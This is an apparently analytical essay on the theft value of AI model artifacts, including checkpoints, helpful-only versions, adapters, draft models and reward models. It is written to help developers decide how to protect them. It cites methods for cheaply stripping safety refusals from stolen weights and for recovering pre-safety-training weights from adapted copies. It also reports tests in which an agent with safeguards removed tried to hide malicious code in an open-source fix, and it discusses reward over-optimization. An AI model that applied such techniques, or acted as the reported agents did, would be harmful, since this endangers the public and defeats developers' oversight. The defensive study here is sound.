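Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. They found that base models could already write the reasoning their trained versions used, and that the range of problems a model can solve at all often narrows as training continues. Six popular training methods gave similar results.

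A thief who can check results automatically, for example by running code, might make up for some of a base model's missing post-training by using it to attempt the same problem many times. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacks if training follows a curriculum (a planned order of problems). The steady gains from Olmo 3's longer run fit either view, since a model may improve by learning something new or by using its existing abilities more reliably.

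Both sides of this dispute give reason to protect the base model, because on either view it is the hardest part to replace. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model already contains the ability, and a thief only has to draw it out. If their critics are right, the thief has to create some of the ability, but results from *How2Everything* suggest this works best from a fully pretrained model.

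### When the thief can also query the finished model

A thief with both a base model and an ordinary account can train the base model on the finished model's outputs. That thief would be better placed than the companies accused of distilling Claude, whose own base models may have been weaker than Anthropic's. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can introduce new patterns of reasoning. The usual obstacles to distilling through an account, such as hidden reasoning traces, still apply.

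Sharing a starting point with the finished model may also help a thief train a stolen checkpoint on that model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student began to name the same animal as its favourite, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

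If the same were true of useful skills, training on the flagship's answers would improve a stolen copy of its own base model more than an unrelated model of equal quality. This inference is weak because the experiments concerned quirks of behaviour, which are very different from the ability to do a day's work.

Later results suggest that even the original effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained the student through an adapter, mostly within a certain range of adapter sizes, but not when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one setting, training raised the share of answers that named a wolf from 9% to 50% with the instructions used in training, but only to 13% without them.

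A developer could measure the advantage of a shared starting point by training its own base model and a comparable open-weight model on the same flagship answers. Until someone does, it makes sense to assume that an account makes a stolen base model more valuable, but to add nothing for the shared starting point.

### Ranking checkpoints by recovery cost

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which a competitor without any stolen file would need $400 million to match the flagship. The base model's figures come from that example, and the rest are newly invented. The order is better supported than the amounts.

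| Stolen file | Recovery cost | Share of value carried | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the middle of post-training | $40 million | 90% | The rest of reinforcement learning |
| Base model | $120 million | 70% | All of post-training |
| Checkpoint from late in pretraining | $140 million | 65% | Mid-training and post-training |
| Previous generation's finished model | $340 million | 15% | Most of a new model |
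| Checkpoint from the first tenth of pretraining | $400 million | 0% | Nearly everything |

The mid-post-training checkpoint comes first because later stages often add less than earlier ones. After fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 66% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 78% for the final 3.1 version. Later training made a bigger difference to its score for following precise instructions, which rose from 37% to 68%, and to its safety score, which rose from 65% to 84%. A checkpoint from this stage may therefore be nearly as capable as the flagship and less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

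A late-pretraining checkpoint is worth only slightly less than the base model, because the mid-training it lacks is short. But mid-training depends on good data, which a competitor might not have.

The previous generation is the hardest to rank because its value depends on how the developer made the new flagship. If the developer post-trained the same base model further, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.1, the older model is in effect a checkpoint from the middle of post-training and belongs near the top. If the developer pretrained a new model from scratch, a thief with the older model has to repeat most of that work to match it. The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model scored under 5% on the 2024 AIME problems, while Olmo 3's first reasoning model of that size scored 77%. Some of that difference comes from newer post-training, which a thief could try to apply to the older model.

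The ranking would be different for dangerous capabilities. A former flagship works as soon as someone loads it. A late checkpoint from the current run needs some preparation but may soon be more dangerous, especially because a base model has usually had little or no training to refuse harmful requests.

The zero for the early checkpoint assumes that the thief can download something better, which may not be true when the model in training is much larger than its rivals. After 5% of pretraining, the larger Olmo 3 model outscored the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model at the end of its pretraining, by 13.3 to 10.4. A developer should therefore compare early checkpoints with the best open-weight model before giving them weaker protection, and repeat the comparison as the run continues.

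## Fine-tuned internal versions and adapters

Developers usually keep fine-tuning a flagship after they finish it, and each round of fine-tuning produces another file. A checkpoint records a model on its way to the flagship, while these later files start from the flagship and add a small change. They fall into four kinds:

- Helpful-only versions, which evaluators use for safety tests.
- Internal-use models, which the developer's own staff use for coding, research and generating training data.
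- Specialized versions, tuned for one customer or one type of task. Anthropic's Claude Gov models, announced in 2025 for US national security agencies, are an example.
- Adapters stored apart from the model, which hold only the change that fine-tuning made.

These categories overlap, since a helpful-only or specialized version may be either a complete model or an adapter. An inventory should record which of the two each version is.

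### Complete fine-tuned copies

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, but usually only slightly. The resulting model is as large as the flagship and keeps most of what the flagship learned in pretraining and post-training. A thief can use its general abilities and ignore the specialization.

Specialization can damage other skills. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that when Llama 2 models were trained further on code and mathematics, full fine-tuning eroded unrelated abilities more than training an adapter did. The K2 team merged its five experts quickly, which suggests that such damage is probably cheap to repair. If the repair cost $10 million, a specialized copy would be worth 97.5% as much as the flagship, given the $400 million recovery cost in the earlier invented example.

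A file labelled as one customer's version may need the same protection as the flagship model, even if the customer uses it only for routine work. It may also refuse fewer requests. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, it said those models are less likely to refuse work with classified material.

### Helpful-only versions

Evaluators often try hard to bring out a helpful-only version's full ability, because a test that underestimates a model is of little use. A thief who took such a version would have a capable model ready for harmful work.

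One reply is that this would save the thief very little, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, 2023) removed nearly all refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. Volkov (*Badllama 3*, 2024) needed 30 minutes on one graphics processor for the Llama 3 model of the same size. OpenAI's researchers did something similar to gpt-oss before publishing its weights, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general capabilities. The more recent tests that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards also support this reply.

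Removing the refusals from a flagship with trillions of parameters would take much more hardware than one processor. But even if it cost $100,000, that would be 0.025% of the $400 million in the example, so measured by recovery cost, the ordinary flagship and its helpful-only version are worth practically the same.

The difference in danger is harder to dismiss. Removing refusals costs little only for someone who can train a very large model and check the result, and a group that obtains a leaked copy may only know how to run it. A model that no longer refuses may also still give poor answers. Wallace and colleagues treated removing refusals and improving answers as separate jobs, and gave gpt-oss further reinforcement learning on biology tasks to find out how dangerous it could become. A thief who stole a helpful-only version that evaluators had already trained in this way wouldn't need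 to do either job.

Refusals matter less if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biological-threat material out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed poorly on the filtered subject after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text. A helpful-only version of such a model would be little more dangerous than the ordinary one. The result may not hold for much larger models, or for skills such as hacking, which overlap with ordinary programming.

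On balance, a helpful-only version needs at least as much protection as the flagship, and whether it needs more depends mainly on who has access to it. Access may be mostly limited to evaluators and outside testers. Giving them an interface instead of the file avoids creating more copies.

### Unrestricted access without a separate file

A developer can also remove safeguards without making a new version of a model, since disabling its classifiers doesn't require any change to the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name, describes tests from July 2026 in which AISI gave several models internet access, removed their usual safeguards and ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and in the most serious case an agent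 tried to hide malicious code in a fix for an open-source project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two with its cyber classifiers disabled.

Internal settings can also reach outsiders by mistake. *国产模型紧追* (Lü Qian, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. From May 2025 to April 2026, it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, over roughly 133 million exchanges. It also switched off the logs that might have revealed the mistake. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of misuse.

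An audit of helpful-only files would miss both cases, so it should also cover the settings and accounts that turn safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring systems and new practices for outside evaluators.

### Models 1 and 2

A developer's most capable model may be one that customers have never used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026) describes two internal models, which it calls Model 1 and Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company.

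*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's judgment that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable". That made Model 2 the company's most capable model as of July 15, 2026, the assessment's cutoff date. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

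The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. CoBench is an internal set of 449 real research and development problems from Anthropic. Lü gives these scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is equivalent to solving about 56 more problems. If each model attempted each problem once, chance would typically change the difference between two models by about 3 points, so this lead is probably real. The older Mythos Preview's 4.5-point lead over Mythos 5 could be due to chance. Anthropic estimates that a system able to fully replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

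On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz equates that to roughly a month of progress, but suspects the index understates the model because Anthropic didn't give it the general skills a public product needs. A rival AI company might care more about the CoBench result, since a model that is good at AI research could help it build its next model.

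If "flagship" means the most capable finished model, whether or not it is on sale, Anthropic's flagship in mid-July was probably Model 2. An auditor who used Mythos 5 as the reference would not see this, because the formula for share of value gives 100% to any file at least as good as the reference. Suppose a competitor would need $500 million to match an internal model, or $50 million if it started from the stolen weights of the best released model. The stolen weights would save it $450 million, so the released model carries 90% of the internal model's value.

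Outsiders can't buy answers from Model 2, which makes it more valuable to a thief. But it was weaker than the released model, Mythos 5, in some areas, so the theft of Mythos 5 could still be the greater risk for a particular dangerous capability. A developer needs to compare the two models on each dangerous capability separately.

Anthropic has other unreleased models besides Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a section on how it covers unreleased models, but its misalignment analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and gives all other models about a page. Some models stay internal because they may be dangerous. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Such a model needs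 the strictest protection while it has no product page or public system card.

An internal model's lead can also disappear quickly. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities "of any model we have released". That comparison leaves out unreleased models, so it doesn't show whether Model 2 was still ahead. The developer can compare its models again whenever it finishes a new one, and change which file it treats as the flagship.

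### How an adapter stores a change

The most common type of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model's weights form large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

adapted matrix = W + BA

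If B is a column containing 2 and −1, and A is a row containing 0.1 and 0.3, their product is

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | −0.3 |

Each row of the change is a multiple of A. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. The rank in this example is 1, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

The saving appears with large matrices. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 parameters. At rank 16, B has 8,192 × 16 parameters and A has 16 × 8,192, for a total of 262,144, or 0.4% of the original number. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up about half a megabyte instead of 134 megabytes.

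Developers often adapt only some of a model's matrices, which makes the file even smaller. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each specialized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can keep one copy of the model in memory and switch between many adapters. Apple announced a system like this for its devices in 2024, with adapters of tens of megabytes for tasks such as summarizing and proofreading.

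An operator can also add BA to W permanently, which is called merging. The result is a complete model of the original size, and it needs the same protection as any other complete copy, even if the file is still named as an adapter.

### Why an adapter needs its base

For an input x, the adapted matrix produces Wx + BAx. A thief with only the adapter can calculate the correction, BAx, but not Wx, which carries nearly all of the model's knowledge. Adding the correction to an unrelated model wouldn't help, because the same position in two separately trained models generally represents different things.

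An adapter may, however, work well enough on a close relative of its base model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-Tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of Llama and added them to the next version, which improved without further training. They transferred full sets of changes rather than adapters, but the result suggests that an adapter for the flagship might also work on a stolen late checkpoint.

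An adapter can be worth far more than its size suggests if the thief also has a suitable base model. Schulman (2025) found in *LoRA Without Regret* that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. This is probably because each attempt gives the model very little information to store, often just whether the answer was right. The experiments used fairly small models, and adapters fell behind full fine-tuning when the demonstrations contained more information than the adapters could hold. If the finding holds for larger runs, a file of a few megabytes could contain the result of an expensive stage of post-training, and a thief who already had the base model would save the cost of repeating that stage.

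Storing internal versions as adapters still has a security benefit, because it reduces the number of complete copies. A developer could keep its helpful-only version as an adapter and control access to it separately from the flagship. Someone who stole only the flagship would then not get the adapter, but this protection is modest because refusals are easy to remove anyway.

### What an adapter reveals

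Even without its base, an adapter discloses something about the model it fits. The dimensions of A and B match those of the matrices they modify, and a typical file has a separate pair for each layer. A reader can therefore learn how wide the model is and how many layers it has. For a conventional model without a mixture-of-experts design, a common estimate is

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × width²

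GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives an estimate of 174 billion parameters, close to the true figure of 175 billion. The estimate fails for mixture-of-experts models, but the layer count and width would still help someone trying to reconstruct an undisclosed architecture.

Adapters can also reveal details of their training. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) used only the adapter to estimate how many images an image generator had been fine-tuned on, with an average error of 0.36 images. The image sets were small, and a language model's adapter may reveal less. Labels and settings stored in the same file can be more informative than the weights, since they may name the customer, the base model or the task.

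### Recovering the original from several copies

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that a model's original weights can be recovered from several copies that each have a different adapter merged into them. Each copy consists of the same original matrix plus a different low-rank change. One copy isn't enough to separate the two, but with enough copies, the original is the only matrix that differs from all of them by a low-rank change.

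The method worked on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Mistral 7B, a language model, with about five to a dozen copies. It recovered Mistral's weights from before training on human preferences, which could matter to a developer that adds safety training at that stage.

The method works only if every copy comes from exactly the same original and the changes are low-rank, which rules out ordinary full fine-tuning. The holder also needs the complete weights of each copy, because the method can't rebuild a model from adapters alone. Rounding each copy separately to 4 bits would probably make exact recovery harder, because rounding errors aren't low-rank.

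A thief with several complete copies of a flagship model already has nearly all of its value, so recovering the original would usually add little. Recovering it matters more when the original is more dangerous than the copies, for example because the developer added refusals through the adapters. In that case, a developer that gives customers separately adapted copies can't count on keeping the original secret.

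A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), used weights to work out which models descended from which. A developer that found a suspicious model online could use similar methods to check whether the model came from one of its internal versions, provided the developer had kept a copy of that version or a record of its weights.

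## Draft models for speculative decoding

Unlike an adapter, which can change what a flagship model writes, a draft model affects only how fast the flagship writes. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and the chips read the weights from memory again for each token. Reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so checking five tokens together takes only slightly longer than producing one. Speculative decoding exploits this by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the flagship checks all at once.

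### How the flagship checks a draft

Two groups at Google published nearly the same method independently: Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Each round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes k tokens in sequence and records the probability, q, that it gave each one.
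2. The flagship reads all k tokens in one pass and computes its own probability, p, for each.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q).
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If there is no rejection, it takes one extra token from the flagship's own probabilities.

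Suppose only three tokens could come next:

| Token | Draft's probability (q) | Flagship's probability (p) | Chance of acceptance if proposed | Proposed and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "lake" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 67% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "sea" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The system rejects the draft's proposal 20% of the time and then always writes "sea", the only token with a higher probability under the flagship than under the draft. The resulting probabilities match the flagship's exactly. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this holds for any draft model, even one that guesses at random, so the draft's quality cannot be judged from the quality of the text that customers receive.

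In practice, small rounding differences between the two ways of running the flagship can change a token. Some operators also loosen the check on purpose to accept more tokens, so the output no longer matches what the flagship would produce alone. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) finds that the loosened rules that save the most passes also lose the most accuracy.

### How many tokens each pass produces

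The acceptance rate is the average probability that the flagship accepts a proposed token. *LK Losses* (2026) expresses it as the overlap between the two models' probabilities, which is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens. In the example, that is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The rate reaches 1 only if the two models give identical probabilities.

For an acceptance rate a and k proposals, Leviathan and colleagues give the expected output as

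tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If the draft model proposes k tokens and the flagship accepts each with probability a, the expected number of tokens per pass is 1 + a + a² + … + a^k. The 1 is the token that the flagship supplies in every round, and each later term a^i is the probability that the first i proposals are all accepted. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.410, or about 3.4 tokens per pass.

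The speed-up is smaller because drafting takes time too. If one step of the draft takes a fraction c of the time of one flagship step, the formula becomes

speed-up = tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that took 14.1 milliseconds per token. Their 4-billion-parameter draft model took 1.8 milliseconds, so the ratio of the two times, c, was about 0.13. With those figures, an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four tokens proposed at a time would make Chinchilla 2.2 times faster. The measured speedups ranged from 1.9 to 2.5 times.

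The formula assumes that every proposed token has the same, independent chance of acceptance. In practice, acceptance rates fall for later tokens in the draft because each guess builds on earlier ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports this decline for all three models it compares, each with seven proposed tokens per pass.

### Why a high acceptance rate does not mean similar ability

A flagship can accept 80% of a draft's tokens even if the draft has much less than 80% of the flagship's ability, because much of any text is easy to predict. Leviathan and colleagues found that an 11-billion-parameter translation model accepted about 20% of the tokens proposed by a table of which token tends to follow which. LaMDA, a chat model with 137 billion parameters, accepted 57% to 61% of the tokens from a draft with 100 million parameters. Making the draft 80 times larger raised the figure only to about 75%.

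The best direct evidence comes from Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, who compared two of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion. They gave the small model text that the large one had written and asked it for the next token at every position. Over 7.6 million tokens, its choice differed from the large model's only 11% of the time. When each model had to write whole answers alone, the gap was far wider:

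| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AIME problems, 2024 and 2025 | 12% | 57% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9% | 45% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8% | 46% |

The small model agreed with the large one on 89% of tokens but scored only about a fifth as high. The test conditions may exaggerate the gap. The small model's 8% on GPQA is well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because many of its answers never finished. On AIME, its answers averaged 28,200 tokens, and the limit was about 32,000. Even in DeepSeek's own tests on the 2024 AIME problems, the small model scored only 40% as high as the large one.

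Fu and colleagues blame accumulated errors for the small model's weaker results. Many of its differences from the large model were harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's", but 4.9% of all tokens, and 2.8% in mathematics, changed the meaning or the course of the reasoning. If every token had the same independent chance of being one of these, the small model would have about a 6% chance of writing 100 tokens of mathematics without one. In speculative decoding, the flagship corrects each mistake before the draft model continues, whereas a stolen draft model running alone has to continue from its own mistakes.

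The team also built a system that used the large model only when a small classifier predicted that the next token would change the reasoning. The large model wrote 11% to 15% of the tokens, and the pair scored 55% on AIME, almost as high as the large model alone. So most of the difference in ability came from a small share of the tokens. The two models were not a deployed draft model and its flagship, and both learned from the same teacher, but their 89% agreement is at least as high as the acceptance rates of most real drafts.

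Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2024), in *Decoding Speculative Decoding*, tested whether better models make better drafts. In more than 350 experiments with older open models, a draft model's accuracy on a task had little correlation with how many of its tokens the target model (the large model that checks them) accepted. They then cut a 7-billion-parameter model down to five layers and skipped most of the usual retraining. As a draft, the smaller model was up to 60% faster than the best existing one, though it would probably perform poorly on its own.

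A draft's ability and its acceptance rate can still rise together. *BASS* (2024) compares three small drafts trained on the same data, and the draft that wrote programs best on its own also had the highest acceptance rate. Acceptance may therefore help to rank similar drafts, but it can't be converted into a share of the flagship's ability, so finding out what a draft can do alone requires testing it without the flagship.

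### Drafts that can run alone

The original kind of draft model is an ordinary small language model, often an existing smaller model from the same family as the flagship. Its only input is the text so far, so it works without the flagship. Leviathan and colleagues found that a draft model about a hundredth of the flagship's size usually gave the best balance of speed and acceptance rate.

For most published pairs, a draft model with a hundredth of the target's parameters would be very weak. But a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would be 28 billion, nearly the size of the capable 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A standalone draft for a very large flagship could therefore be useful, and the developer should test it for dangerous capabilities as it would any other smaller model in the same family.

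Some draft models are made from the target model itself. *T2D* (2026) prunes the target to make the draft model, then trains the result on the target's answers to 250,000 queries. *Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes two other designs. One drafts with the target but skips some of its layers, so it needs no second model. The other drafts with a low-precision version of the target. If a developer stores such a version of its flagship as a separate file, that file should be valued as a quantized copy of the flagship.

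### Prediction heads that cannot run alone

Most newer designs attach a small prediction head to the flagship. The head reads the text along with the flagship's hidden states, or features, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces for every token. In *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction*, Cohen and Ramanovich (2026) call a standalone draft "blind" to this internal state. On Google's Pixel 9 phones, attached heads were at least 50% faster than standalone drafts of similar size.

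*EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used head of this kind. It combines features from a low, a middle and a high layer of the target, adds the latest token, and passes the result through a single layer to predict the next token. For later guesses, it uses its own output in place of features the target has not yet computed.

Multi-token prediction (MTP) modules are similar to draft models, but developers usually train them along with the main model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that each module in DeepSeek-V3 has its own layer but shares the main model's embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and its output head, which turns such lists into token probabilities. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the GLM, MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next models use the same design.

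A head can't produce sensible text without the flagship, because it needs the flagship's features as input. A draft stored in a separate file may also depend on the main model. Google publishes the draft for its open Gemma 4 models as a separate file, for example. *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* says that this draft is "not independent", because it builds on the main model's last-layer activations. An inventory should therefore record what each draft takes as input.

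A head is mainly useful to a thief who already has the flagship or a close copy of it. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) ran Gemma's draft model with a 4-bit copy of the main model and roughly doubled the copy's speed. But such a thief could also train a new head. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 530,000 conversations with answers written by the target model, which is very little training compared with a flagship's. A stolen head would save the thief that work and some running costs, but almost none of the recovery cost.

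### Sizes and acceptance rates in recent reports

DeepSeek has published unusually high acceptance rates. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 85% to 90% for one extra token per pass, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 80% to 90% in real use, with generation 1.8 times faster. Rates are lower when the module predicts further ahead than it did in training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reducing this drop by training three prediction layers that share one set of parameters.

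*SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi et al., 2026) tested several designs on the same 880 prompts. The table combines its results with those of other reports. The acceptance rates come from solving the formula above for a, so each is an average over all positions in the draft.

| Target model | Draft | Runs alone? | Proposals per pass | Tokens per pass | Implied acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
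| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion (1.4% of the target) | Yes | 3 | 2.44 | 68% | Abramovich and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | EAGLE-3 head | No | 3 | 2.44 | 68% | Abramovich and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion (0.3%) | Yes | 3 | 2.43 | 67% | Abramovich and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | EAGLE-3 head | No | 3 | 2.22 | 61% | Abramovich and colleagues |
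| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | MTP module | No | 3 | 2.55 | 70% | Abramovich and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Next | MTP module | No | 3 | 2.81 | 77% | Abramovich and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 4-bit | Separate MTP draft | No | 2 | 2.37 to 2.60 | 77% to 86% | Sah |
| GLM-5 | MTP module | No | 4 | 2.76 | 70% | *GLM-5* |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | MTP module | No | 7 | 3.45 | 73% | *Nemotron 3 Super* |

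The Gemma and GLM-5 figures come from other prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

The rate also depends on the text and the settings. With the same Llama draft, each pass produced 2.72 tokens on coding but 2.14 on role-play, which is harder to predict. When the target model sampled from its probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely token, the average fell from 2.44 to 1.98.

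### What a stolen draft reveals

A standalone draft model normally reveals the flagship's vocabulary, because it uses the same one so that the check can compare probabilities token by token. Chen and colleagues trained their draft model for Chinchilla with Chinchilla's tokenizer and dataset. An EAGLE-3 head may reveal only part of the vocabulary, because developers usually limit its output to about 32,000 common tokens to save time.

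A head also reveals the flagship's width. An EAGLE-3 head joins three feature vectors from the flagship, each as long as the flagship's layers are wide, so its first matrix has an input dimension three times that width. Unlike a full set of adapters, a head doesn't reveal the number of layers, and width alone isn't enough to estimate the number of parameters.

A draft file may contain some of the flagship's own weights. *EAGLE* (2024), which introduced the forerunner of EAGLE-3, uses the target's embedding table and output head unchanged. Whether the draft's file includes copies of them depends on how the developer saves it. For a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the two parts total about 2.1 billion parameters. They only translate between tokens and lists of numbers, so a thief couldn't use them on their own to answer questions. A pruned draft such as T2D's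 contains altered pieces of the flagship's inner layers, which might reveal more about its architecture.

It is less clear what a thief could learn from a draft's training. Developers often distil drafts from the flagship's answers, so a standalone draft probably imitates the flagship's style. If the flagship reasons in text that customers never see, the draft has to predict that text too and might imitate it when run alone, though a small model's imitations could be too poor to train on. A draft trained on real customer traffic might also have memorized some of it. Both risks are conjecture, but a developer could check for them with fairly little effort by running its draft alone and searching a large sample of the output for hidden reasoning, internal instructions and customers' text.

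## Reward models, verifiers and preference data

Reward models, verifiers and preference data help a developer make a flagship model, because post-training consists largely of deciding, millions of times, which of a model's attempts are good. A draft model, by contrast, speeds up a flagship that already exists.

### How comparisons become a score

A preference record usually compares two answers to the same question. To make a reward model, engineers typically take an existing language model and replace the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train the model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher reward.

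The usual method goes back to a 1952 paper on ranking by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

probability = e^(A's reward) ÷ (e^(A's reward) + e^(B's reward))

The loss for a pair in which the judge chose one answer and rejected the other is

loss = log(1 + e^(rejected answer's reward − chosen answer's reward))

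Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The formula turns that gap of 0.8 into a 69% probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.37. If training widens the gap to 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If the model had swapped the two scores, the probability would be 31% and the loss 1.17, so the worst mistakes produce the largest corrections. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing because only the gap matters, so a single reward has no meaning without others from the same model.

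Much of a reward model's ability to judge answers comes from the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several open models and found that, in mathematics, those based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those based on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. This gives developers a reason to build reward models from their strongest language models. If a developer builds one from its flagship and updates all the weights, the result is close to a complete copy of the flagship without its last component, and it needs the same protection. The rest of this section covers reward models built from weaker models.

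### How reinforcement learning uses the score

When a reward model is the scorer in reinforcement learning, the model in training eventually starts to produce answers that the reward model overrates, such as long and confident ones. Engineers usually limit the problem by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

net reward = reward − λ × log(new model's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability)

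The logarithm, averaged over the new model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Malik and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.05. At that setting, an answer with a reward of 3 that has become 100 times as likely as at the start earns a net reward of 2.77.

The classic study of what happens without enough restraint is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the KL divergence,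 the gain in gold score follows

gain = d × (α − β × d) when a system picks the best of several answers

gain = d × (α − β × log d) in reinforcement learning

α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast over-optimization reduces that improvement. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from a given reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, so a competitor that already has a strong model may gain less from a stolen reward model. The drift penalty worked much like stopping early, although they warned that this could depend on their settings. All the models were of the GPT-3 generation.

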